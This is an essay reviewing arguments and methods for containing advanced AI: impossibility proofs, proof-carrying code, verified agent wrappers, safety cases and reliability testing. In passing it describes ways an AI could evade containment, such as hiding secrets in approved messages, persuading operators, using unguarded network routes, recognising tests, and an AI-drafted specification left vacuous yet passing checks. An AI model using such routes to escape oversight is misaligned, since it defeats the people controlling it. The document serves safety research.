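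Results for the networks used in AI follow a similar pattern. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If their arithmetic uses a fixed number of digits, as on real chips, an algorithm can decide whether any input produces a given result, but in the worst case this is at least as hard as any problem in NEXP. The proof allows any scheme for encoding word positions.

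*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several more results. Agarwal showed in 2026 that checking a non-trivial alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard for networks that pass data forward only once, and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Großmann uses these results to argue against expecting general guarantees, but notes that they describe the worst case and that a restricted system or a simple property may be easy to verify.

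### Systems that rewrite themselves, and systems that people trust

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general test can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building models only from operations already proved to be aligned, and guaranteeing that each model stops after finitely many steps. This method can produce infinitely many models, each proved to be aligned without a general test.

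Gumbau Mezquita replies that this works only while the system doesn't change. He assumes that a true AGI can run any program and rewrite itself without limit, and he proves that no algorithm can tell, for all such systems, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He accepts that someone could verify a single finite system at a single moment, though this may take too long to be practical. He thinks adding a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because any supervisor capable enough would also be an AGI and need its own supervisor.

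Gumbau Mezquita's conclusions depend heavily on his definition of AGI. A designer could let a system adopt only those changes that a cautious checker approves. If the checker was sound, each approved version would be safe. He regards such schemes as sacrifices, and they are, because the system would have to give up some harmless improvements. But it might still be very capable, and its operators would care little whether it counted as "general".

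In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a different result, that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve, at least some of the time, each problem that a person can provably solve.

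In the simplest version of their proof, a program uses the system to check whether the program itself always finishes. If the system's answer is yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. An accurate system can't answer yes, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can follow this argument and be sure that the program stops, but the system can never give that answer. People can therefore solve a problem that the system can't.

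Under this definition, a system lacks human-level reasoning if it fails on even one contrived problem, and the people who solve that problem do so by assuming the system is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan themselves say that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible and still useful. A system that handled everything except contrived problems about its own answers would be good enough for most purposes.

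### A theorem that covers every agent

Kornai wants guarantees that are "deductive, as opposed to algorithmic". A deductive guarantee is a theorem about every system of a certain kind, whereas an algorithmic guarantee would come from an inspector that examines systems one at a time. For example, no program will ever find a whole number n for which n² + n is odd. We can be certain of this without reading any program's code, even for programs that rewrite themselves or that nobody has written yet.

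Kornai hopes to make an ethical principle bind AGIs as arithmetic does. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack.

The evenness of n² + n can be proved for every integer n, but some programs do harm people, so harmlessness cannot be proved for every program. Kornai's theorem would have to cover only agents that act for purposes and reason about what they do. Someone would then have to establish that a given machine is such an agent, and for arbitrary machines that seems to be the kind of question that Rice's theorem makes undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues' point about recognising superintelligence seems to matter more here than in their own argument. Kornai could fairly answer, as CSER did, that people need to classify only the machine in front of them, but his approach would still require inspecting that machine.

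Kornai himself calls this contrast "a distinction without a difference" wherever there is a Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and programming. Under such a correspondence, every proof is also a program, and the statement it proves describes the type of result the program returns. A computer can then check a proof the same way it checks whether the parts of a program fit together. However, philosophical arguments of any depth have so far existed only in ordinary language, and Kornai is unsure whether any such correspondence holds there. Even where the correspondence holds, the halting problem does not return, because checking a finished formal proof always ends, although searching for one may go on forever.

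### Has anyone shown that control is possible?

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) places the burden of proof on those who believe people can control a highly capable AI. He writes that computer scientists usually make sure a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, but that he could find no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that this one can be.

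He also tries to prove that they can't. An AI cannot follow the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it, so no machine can carry out every order. This is correct, but it is equally true of people who take orders, and a self-driving car that ignored the order would not endanger anybody.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" A car that takes every command literally stops in the middle of the motorway. A car with some common sense pulls over at the first safe place, and one that guesses at intentions drives to the next rest stop. A car that makes all the decisions itself might stop at a gym without being asked, because the passenger needs exercise. Yampolskiy argues that people gain safety by giving up control and gain control by giving up safety, and that no arrangement provides both in full.

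This rules out control only for someone who insists on 100% of both. Yampolskiy does, because he thinks partial safety is worth nothing when extinction is at stake. That is hard to accept, since cutting the yearly chance of extinction from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million, the figure Kornai himself proposes, would be an enormous gain. Yampolskiy also grants that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses, so the argument depends on where control fails between that program and a superintelligence.

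He fairly quotes two people who disagree with him about the burden of proof. Yudkowsky observes that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of how hard it is, unless they lead to a proof of impossibility. Neither reply shows that control is possible, and Yudkowsky thinks it more likely than not that the problem is solvable but nobody will solve it in time.

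In a podcast interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his reasoning as numbered premises. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more, and no complex software has ever done that. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code in its environment, which a guarantee about the original code wouldn't cover.

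The remark about code stored elsewhere is good and counts against any proof that covers only the program in the box. The analogy with perpetual motion is weaker. Perpetual motion violates the conservation of energy, which applies to every machine, but no known law rules out every way of controlling an AI. The undecidability theorems rule out only general tests. A bug also need not lead to catastrophe if a working barrier stands between it and the world.

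### An argument from evolution

Remmelt Ellen and his mentor, the systems theorist Forrest Landry, argue that AGI cannot be made safe, for reasons that have little to do with computability. They define AGI as machinery that can maintain and reproduce its own parts without people. To stay safe, it would have to sense its effects on the world, compare them with its goals and correct any errors, but it could only ever track a tiny fraction of those effects. Some of the effects it missed would happen to help its components survive and multiply, and those components would become more common, whatever goals its designers gave it.

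Ellen and Landry next argue that machines and people need different surroundings. Making computer chips takes extreme heat, for example, while people need temperatures fairly close to room temperature. Over time, they conclude, selection would remake the planet to suit the machines, and humanity would die out. Landry has estimated that this would take less than 500 years.

In an online discussion with Ellen, a critic agreed that this could happen but disputed that it must. The critic argued that machines could expand into the rest of the solar system, and that people sometimes forgo an obvious advantage for many generations, as India's Hindu majority does by not eating cows. A superhuman system, the critic added, might keep such a rule far better. Ellen replied that some machines in a large enough population would always stay on Earth, and that examples from human society don't apply to machines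 that can replace their own parts.

The disagreement is about whether error correction can keep up with selection. Evolution needs copies that differ, and computers can compare copies and discard any that have changed. Ellen and Landry would say that this protects the code but not the countless physical effects of the hardware that runs it. They may have identified a real long-term danger, but to call the problem unsolvable, they would need to show that selection outpaces every possible method of correction. Ellen's summary of the argument leaves out the formal reasoning.

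### Safeguards outside the program

Yampolskiy also co-wrote one of the better replies to the impossibility proofs, including his own. In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) note that his argument and that of Alfonseca and colleagues both assume that the protection must be part of the AI's code and that someone must predict what the AI will do before calling it safe. The proofs don't apply to safeguards in the AI's surroundings. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest, for instance, placing security functions on hardware physically separate from the main processor.

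A mechanical governor that caps the pump's speed at 100 makes all four programs in the table safe, including the one that depends on Goldbach's conjecture. No one has to predict what a program will do, because the governor acts only when a program would push the speed above that limit.

A governor works only if people can say in advance which physical action to block. That is easy for a pump but much harder for an AI that gives advice, because the harm may come from what somebody does after reading a reasonable-looking answer. The governor must also work every time, against a system that may be trying to get around it. But it is far simpler than the AI it restrains, so engineers have a much better chance of proving its design correct.

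## The case for barriers whose correctness is proved

However intelligent an AI system is, it will never find two even numbers with an odd sum. Tegmark and Omohundro base their proposal on such limits. If engineers have proved that a lock opens only for the right key, a superintelligence can't open it with a wrong one, provided that the proof describes the real lock. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want dangerous hardware and software to act only after checking a proof that the action meets a written specification. An AI could supply the proof without anyone having to trust it, because even an AI with bad intentions can't prove a falsehood.

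The undecidability results are not much of an obstacle here, because engineers can throw away any design they can't prove safe.

### Code that carries its own proof

Their basic tool is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the late 1990s. It offers a way to accept the safe program that the cautious pump checker rejected, which sets the speed to 150 if n² + n is odd. With proof-carrying code, whoever wants the program to run has to supply the missing reasoning:

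1. The pump's owner publishes the specification, which is that the speed never exceeds 100.
2. A producer, who may be a person, a company or an AI, writes the program.
3. The owner's computer works out mechanically what must be true for the program to meet the specification. Here the statement is: "For every whole number n, if n² + n is odd, then 150 is at most 100."
4. The producer attaches a proof of that statement. Since 150 is not at most 100, the proof has to establish that n² + n is never odd, which takes two lines.
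5. A small checker on the owner's computer confirms that each line follows from the rules of logic. Only then does the program run.

Without the third step, a producer could attach a valid proof about some other program. The step also protects against tampering, because altering the program on its way to the pump changes the statement, and the old proof then fails unless it also shows that the altered program is safe. The program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture is rejected until somebody proves the conjecture.

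The scheme works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to check the one it is given. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof language that is 300 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read in full. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

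They also expect AI to get much better at searching for proofs by splitting them into parts. A proof that consists of 40 yes-or-no choices has 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion, but splitting it into two independent halves reduces the number to 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, about two million.

### Hardware that refuses to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical equipment. "Provably compliant hardware" is hardware that provably meets a formal specification, such as an aeroplane that will not fly into buildings or an AI chip that runs only programs that come with a proof. A secure component checks each request before the device acts. Other rules, also enforced by hardware, would govern how people may change the specification, for example by a vote.

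In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software would produce only designs that are provably safe for people. If that safeguard failed, the DNA synthesis machine would not run the job, and if that failed too, the drones would not take off.

They also suggest a kill switch based on digital tokens. An AI chip would need a steady supply of tokens, which expire quickly, so the issuer could shut the system down by not sending more. They compare this to laboratory bacteria bred to depend on a rare chemical so that they die if they escape. Unlike a red button, which has to work when somebody presses it, this switch stops the machine if the issuer does nothing.

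These devices need tamper-resistant hardware, and many of them need digital signatures, whose security rests on unproved assumptions. They also need specifications, some of which are far harder to write than others. "The lock opens only for this key" is easy to state precisely. To prove that a strand of DNA is safe, someone would first have to define "safe" in terms of what the strand does inside a human body. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody can yet formalise "Don't harm humans", and would begin with easier requirements, such as blocking access to a computer without valid credentials.

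Their most ambitious idea is to verify the AGI itself. They doubt that anyone will prove much about large neural networks, so they would use the networks to learn and then have AI translate what the networks learned into ordinary code with a proof of correctness. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared this to rocketry. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly to the space station, people would ask him to write the method down as code, which they would then verify, instead of putting him in the cockpit.

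Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that AI can extract in this way grows with intelligence. He may be right, but the 2023 paper acknowledges that the translation might require an AI at the level of AGI, and by then it could be too late. Barriers that are proved correct don't depend on this conjecture, so they are the stronger half of the proposal.

### Is proof the only path?

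Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that, because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events can violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that sequence.

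This is right in principle. If a finite machine is safe in every state it can reach, checking each of those states would prove it. But even a small machine can have too many states to check, and there may be no shorter proof. A barrier could therefore be safe even if nobody can ever prove it, and an AI could search it for flaws forever without finding one. The argument gives keepers a good reason to prefer a barrier with a proof, but it doesn't show that every barrier without one will fail.

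### World models and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, deals with requirements about a system's effects on its surroundings, such as not bursting a pipe, rather than about values inside a program, such as a pump's speed. A "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that draws on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes that the system meets the specification within the model.

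The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Suppose the pipe bursts above 10 bar, and measurements suggest a pressure of 7 to 8 bar when the pump runs at full speed. A cautious model might include pressures up to 9 bar. If the verifier proves that the pipe holds throughout that range, the guarantee will still hold despite modest errors in the measurements. This is a more rigorous version of what engineers already do for pipes, but doing it for a new virus would require a model of human biology that nobody has.

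The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding this line of work since 2024. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme was set up to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that enforces such guarantees.

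The plan has changed a lot. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have developed specialised AI for the gatekeeper, and moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary skills to arrive without the funding. His successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the plan also changed because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

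This is a setback for the part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan that requires every maker of powerful chips to refuse unproved code. But a company that wants a proved barrier around its own system doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), set out eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify a component for six weeks, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the last week is for review. ARIA wants the attackers because a valid proof may rest on an incomplete specification or on assumptions that fail in use.

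### Proving the software around the AI

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, usually affects the world through ordinary software that turns the model's output into a payment, a web request or a change to a file. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) leave the model alone and prove that this software never does anything forbidden. They compare this safeguard to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost, whatever the cause.

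The proof represents the AI as an "oracle", which here means an empty procedure that may return any value of a certain type, rather than Bostrom's question-answering machine. The type lists the kinds of action the AI can request and the details it must supply. The proof assumes nothing about which action the AI will choose, an approach programmers call "havoc" semantics.

A toy example shows why this is enough. Suppose an agent's only outside action is to request a payment in whole pounds. Let t be the total paid so far today, starting at 0, and let a be the amount the AI requests. The software follows one rule:

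If 0 < a ≤ 50 and t + a ≤ 200, pay a and replace t with t + a.
Otherwise, pay nothing and leave t unchanged.

No single payment can exceed £50, because the software checks the amount before paying. The daily total, t, can't exceed £200 either. It starts at 0, and the software pays an amount a only if t + a is at most 200. If the software refuses, t stays the same. So t remains at or below 200 after any number of requests. The proof doesn't depend on why the AI requests a particular amount, so the same limit applies to an AI that is highly skilled at embezzlement and to one that picks amounts at random.

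### The soundness theorem

Real software is more complicated than this rule, so Moon and Varshney describe it in two ways. The abstract model M is simple enough to reason about, and the implementation I is closer to the working program. In the toy example, M could store the total in pounds, and I could store a list of payments in pence.

At step i, the software is in state sᵢ, the AI requests action aᵢ, the software emits event eᵢ (a payment, say, or nothing), and the state becomes sᵢ₊₁. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) says whether such a step is acceptable. Each description has its own version of the policy, Π_M and Π_I. The theorem needs two assumptions:

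- **A1.** In the abstract model, Π_M holds at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
- **A2.** The implementation refines the abstract model. That means the two start in matching states, every step of I has a matching step of M with the same action, and whenever the step of M satisfies Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies Π_I.

The conclusion is that, for any AI whatsoever,

Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds for every i ≥ 0.

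In words, the implementation never takes a step that its policy forbids, whatever the AI requests.

The proof follows the AI's requests one at a time. In the toy example, the states match when the list of payments in pence adds up to 100 times the total in pounds. Both start at zero. If the implementation adds a payment of 4,000 pence to its list, the abstract model adds £40 to its total, so they still match. Repeating this for each request gives a complete run of the abstract model with the same requests. By A1 every step of that run is safe, so by A2 the implementation is safe too. Replacing the AI with a more capable one changes only the sequence of requests, and A1 covers all sequences.

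The theorem doesn't cover effects that bypass the software. To apply it to a working system, Moon and Varshney must also assume "effect exclusivity", which means that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface and appears in the model as an event. If the agent can also reach the bank through an unguarded network connection, the theorem still holds but doesn't limit what the agent can spend.

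A test of the method used PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. The checked version lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, accepted all the final proofs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Given a mix of permitted and forbidden requests, the compiled program recorded only permitted events.

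PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney say the method has not yet been shown to work on commercial frameworks that have dozens.

A proof can also be valid when the policy omits a necessary condition. Suppose the programmer of the payment software forgets to require that the amount a is positive. The AI requests a payment of −£1,000, which the bank ignores, but the software lowers its total to −1,000. The AI can then make 24 payments of £50, or £1,200 in all, before the recorded total t reaches 200, and the theorem that t never exceeds 200 still holds.

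### Empirical, distributional and universal guarantees

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the adversarial scenarios they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the cases somebody tested. A distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, much as the random sample of values of n² + n + 41 supported a claim about the range it came from. A universal guarantee covers every value the AI can choose from the menu. If S(γ) is the set of scenarios that a guarantee γ covers, then

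S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal).

They place red teaming and attempts to read a model's reasoning on the lowest level. Training a model on human feedback can reach the middle level if its assumptions hold, and only their own method reaches the highest. Ordinary sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer, rank as empirical because engineers audit and test them but do not usually prove them correct.

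The ranking is fair if all three guarantees concern the same interface, but in practice they often don't. A red team attacking a complete system might break in through a bug in the operating system, while the universal guarantee rests on the assumption that there are no such bugs. The guarantee covers every request on the menu but not everything that could go wrong, so the tests may cover dangers that the proof leaves out. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend putting a sandbox beneath the proved software.

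### What a boundary can and cannot stop

The method applies to requirements that software can check by looking at a requested action, its details, the resulting event and the system's own records. Moon and Varshney call these requirements "boundary-enforceable" and contrast them with those about what an AI says.

| Requirement | What the software would have to judge | Can the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
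| Pay no more than £50 at a time | The amount | Yes |
| Connect only to approved servers | The address | Yes |
| Delete nothing outside one folder | The file's location | Yes |
| Never reveal a secret | The recipient, and anything a permitted message might encode | Only in part |
| Tell the user the truth | What the message means, and the facts | No |
| Don't persuade the guard to open the box | The effect on the guard | No |

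Many of the most feared actions belong in the upper half of the table. A system has to send data across a network to copy itself to an outside server, and it has to change something outside itself to disable its monitors. If the menu contains no such action and effect exclusivity holds, the system can't do either through the software, however well it plans.

Software can only partly protect the secret. It can block messages to strangers, but an AI could hide the secret in the wording of a message to an approved recipient, as Lampson's confined program hid data in a bill.

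An AI can bypass the barrier by persuading a person to act for it. The payment software can't pay out more than £200 a day, but the AI might convince its owner to transfer £10,000 by hand. Yudkowsky also won his role-play by persuasion. A proof about an agent's actions doesn't cover what people do after reading its messages.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions on the menu are. If one of them is "run any command on this computer", the proof puts little limit on what the AI can do. Developers like such general-purpose tools because they make agents useful, so a strong guarantee means giving up some usefulness. Lampson's rule for complete confinement had the same drawback, but the loss is smaller here because a company can add actions one at a time and prove a limit for each.

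### How much of the work AI can do

For decades, the main obstacle to proofs about software was the labour they required. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one line per person per day. But HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by expert teams.

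AI has sharply cut the labour of proving software correct, at least for small programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models a formal specification and asked for both a program and a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. They had five attempts on most tasks and received the error messages after each failure.

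Tegmark, a co-author, presented these figures in his November 2025 talk. He also said that success on an easier task, completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. But the 96% counts every program that at least one of the tested models could verify. The best single model verified about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

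The percentages also reflect different kinds of evidence. *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that Dafny and Verus leave most of the logic to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean user guides the proof with a series of commands. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, but a pass from Verus is a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus. Proof-carrying code needs a proof that accompanies the program, so the Lean figure, the lowest of Tegmark's three, was the most relevant to his own proposal.

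Results in Lean have improved a lot since then. *Eureka* (November 2026) compares systems on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks. General-purpose models proved fewer than 20% of them, even with 128 attempts each, while systems that revise their work in response to Lean's feedback all proved at least 84.7%. This suggests that how people use a model matters about as much as the model. VERINA is much smaller than the set behind the 27% figure, so the difference between 27% and 84.7% doesn't measure a year's progress.

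AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms, has been harder. In *P³* (August 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 33.8% of them when it wrote the program first and then the proof, and 44.2% when it planned both together. Tegmark and Omohundro said in 2023 that producing the two together was often better.

The cost can be small. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that a system based on Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a test set in a run that cost $111. Under stricter rules about which axioms, or unproved assumptions, a proof may use, the system solved 96.

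Larger programs are now the main challenge. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, reports that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Tegmark's group is trying to verify the messaging app Signal. *Vero* (2026) tests AI agents on whole collections of related code and gives credit only for complete proofs, because the agent's code may violate any requirement left unproved.

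Complete proofs can still leave out something that users care about. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced 52 verified programs for 100 medium-difficulty programming-contest problems. Only six passed the contest's own tests, while 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. The proofs covered only whether the answers were correct, so a program could be verified and still take far too long to run.

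As AI takes over writing the code and the proofs, the specification becomes the part that most needs human attention. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping them find omissions. Moon and Varshney let AI draft theirs, starting from a trusted template. They normally hid the program's code from the AI so that it couldn't just describe what the code already did.

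When they let it see the code of a program that didn't fit the template, it left the relevant record blank. The safety claim was then trivially true because it had nothing to apply to, and it passed all three of their automatic quality checks. With the payment software, this would be like proving that every payment in the log is below £50 when the software never logs anything.

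## The case for tested, layered barriers, and what testing can show

Engineers and doctors have made flying, nuclear power and anaesthesia far safer with very little help from mathematical proof. They mostly added backups, interlocks and alarms, tested them, and investigated whatever went wrong. People who take the empirical view of AI containment expect the same methods to work on AI, at least for systems not far beyond human ability.

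It is harder to show how safe layered barriers are. Testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 uses, but usually not one in a billion. An AI that recognises when it is being tested can undermine even the weaker claim.

### Safety without proof

The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024. Nobody has proved that airliners are safe, but they have a second engine, spare hydraulic systems and a second pilot. Crews can also report their own mistakes confidentially, so airlines learn from harmless errors as well as accidents.

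The US Institute of Medicine estimated that anaesthesia deaths fell from about two per 10,000 patients in the early 1980s to fewer than one per 200,000 by the end of the 1990s. Monitors that sound an alarm when a patient's blood oxygen drops probably contributed. Simple interlocks also help. Each gas cylinder has a pattern of holes specific to its gas that matches pins on the anaesthetic machine, so even a tired anaesthetist can't fit a nitrous oxide cylinder to the oxygen connection.

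Turchin models AI containment on a nuclear power plant. When neutron detectors show that a reaction is starting to run away, rods drop into the reactor to absorb the neutrons. If the rods fail, pumps flood the reactor with water, which also absorbs neutrons. A concrete shell surrounds the reactor, with an exclusion zone beyond it. Turchin's equivalents for AI are a fail-safe design, monitors that catch the system when it first turns against its owners, isolation from the outside world, and last-resort ways to stop a system that has escaped. People could also limit how often they run the most capable AI. For example, they could ask it once for a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, and then use only that program.

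With several layers, no single one has to be nearly perfect. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, the shutdown software fails at that rate, and the containment building fails one time in 100 when it is needed. Then radiation escapes once in

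10 × 10,000 × 100 = 10 million years.

I made up all of these inputs except the one for the software, but they are all plausible, and the result is only ten times the yearly risk that Kornai allows for an AGI.

 The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently of one another and of the emergency itself.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a particular system in a particular setting is tolerable. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator makes the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws. Older rules mostly list practices, and an operator can follow them all without anyone knowing whether they made the platform safer.

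The owner of the payment agent in the previous section might make a safety case that the AI can't cost them more than £200 a day. The proof about the payment software supports part of this claim. The owner also has to show that the agent can't reach the bank another way, and could use a network audit and a report from hired attackers who tried to get round the software. The agent might also persuade someone to make a transfer by hand, so the owner could require two people to approve each manual transfer and then test whether a persuasive person can fool them both. Even people who prefer proof will usually need these other kinds of evidence.

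AI developers and governments have taken up the idea. In January 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and at the non-profit Redwood Research published a sketch of a safety case for the claim that an AI agent working inside an AI company won't leak sensitive data. The main evidence comes from a red team, whose members play the attacker and try to get a model to leak data past the company's safeguards in a copy of the working environment. The argument holds only if the red team draws out the model's full ability to leak data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the company forecasts cautiously from the results.

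Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 calls for safety case reviews before releasing models that reach certain dangerous capability levels. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) makes a similar argument that the company's models from that summer pose no significant risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions by the models themselves that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report doesn't cover people who deliberately use the models to do harm.

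Safety cases can go badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. A long record without disaster is evidence of safety, but it supports only a limited claim.

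### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, a tester can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. The largest value left is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

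Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a test run has no failures, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials support a bound of one in 1,000. With one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

Engineers need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure to support the nuclear figure of one failure in 10,000 demands, and that many tests is feasible. For a device that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in 10⁹ flight-hours, so a tester would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years, without one.

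The aviation limit is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board.

Copies of the program can share the testing. With 10,000 copies, the 340,000 years shrink to 34, and an AI company running a million copies could finish in about four months. But each copy would need a different stream of realistic input, because repeating the same test a million times counts as only one test. Any change to the program also restarts the testing, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes.

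### Software that lives depend on

The rule of three doesn't account for programmers fixing the bugs that testing reveals, but even with these repairs, very high reliability could take impractically long to reach. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined the effect of repairs using data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would reduce its failure rate to one in a billion ten-hour flights. But each bug shows up less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

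Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

They also worked out what somebody with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean run. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

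t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. Anyone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, has to more or less believe the system is that reliable before the test starts.

A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a method has produced a reliable enough product ten times out of ten, similar reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will also be reliable enough, and about an 8% chance that it won't.

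Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that people could show by testing to be very reliable. If inputs arrive slowly in use but a tester can run through them quickly, a short test covers a long period of service. The table shows the expected wait for the first failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in real use | Expected wait for one failure |
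|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

This is encouraging for containment, because an AI's operators can decide how many requests a gate accepts. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to check whether each answer is right. If the answers are easy enough to check, the gate is probably also a good candidate for a proof.

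Regulators have mostly approved aircraft software without any such demonstration. The guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss relied on good practice and documentation. They set no numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy numbers. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on software to fly, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it couldn't fully verify that software.

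The A320 family has since flown for hundreds of millions of hours. This is good evidence for the empirical view, but it came after the decision to let people fly on the aircraft. Even 300 million hours without a catastrophic software failure would support only an upper bound of one failure per 100 million hours, ten times the rate the official limit allows.

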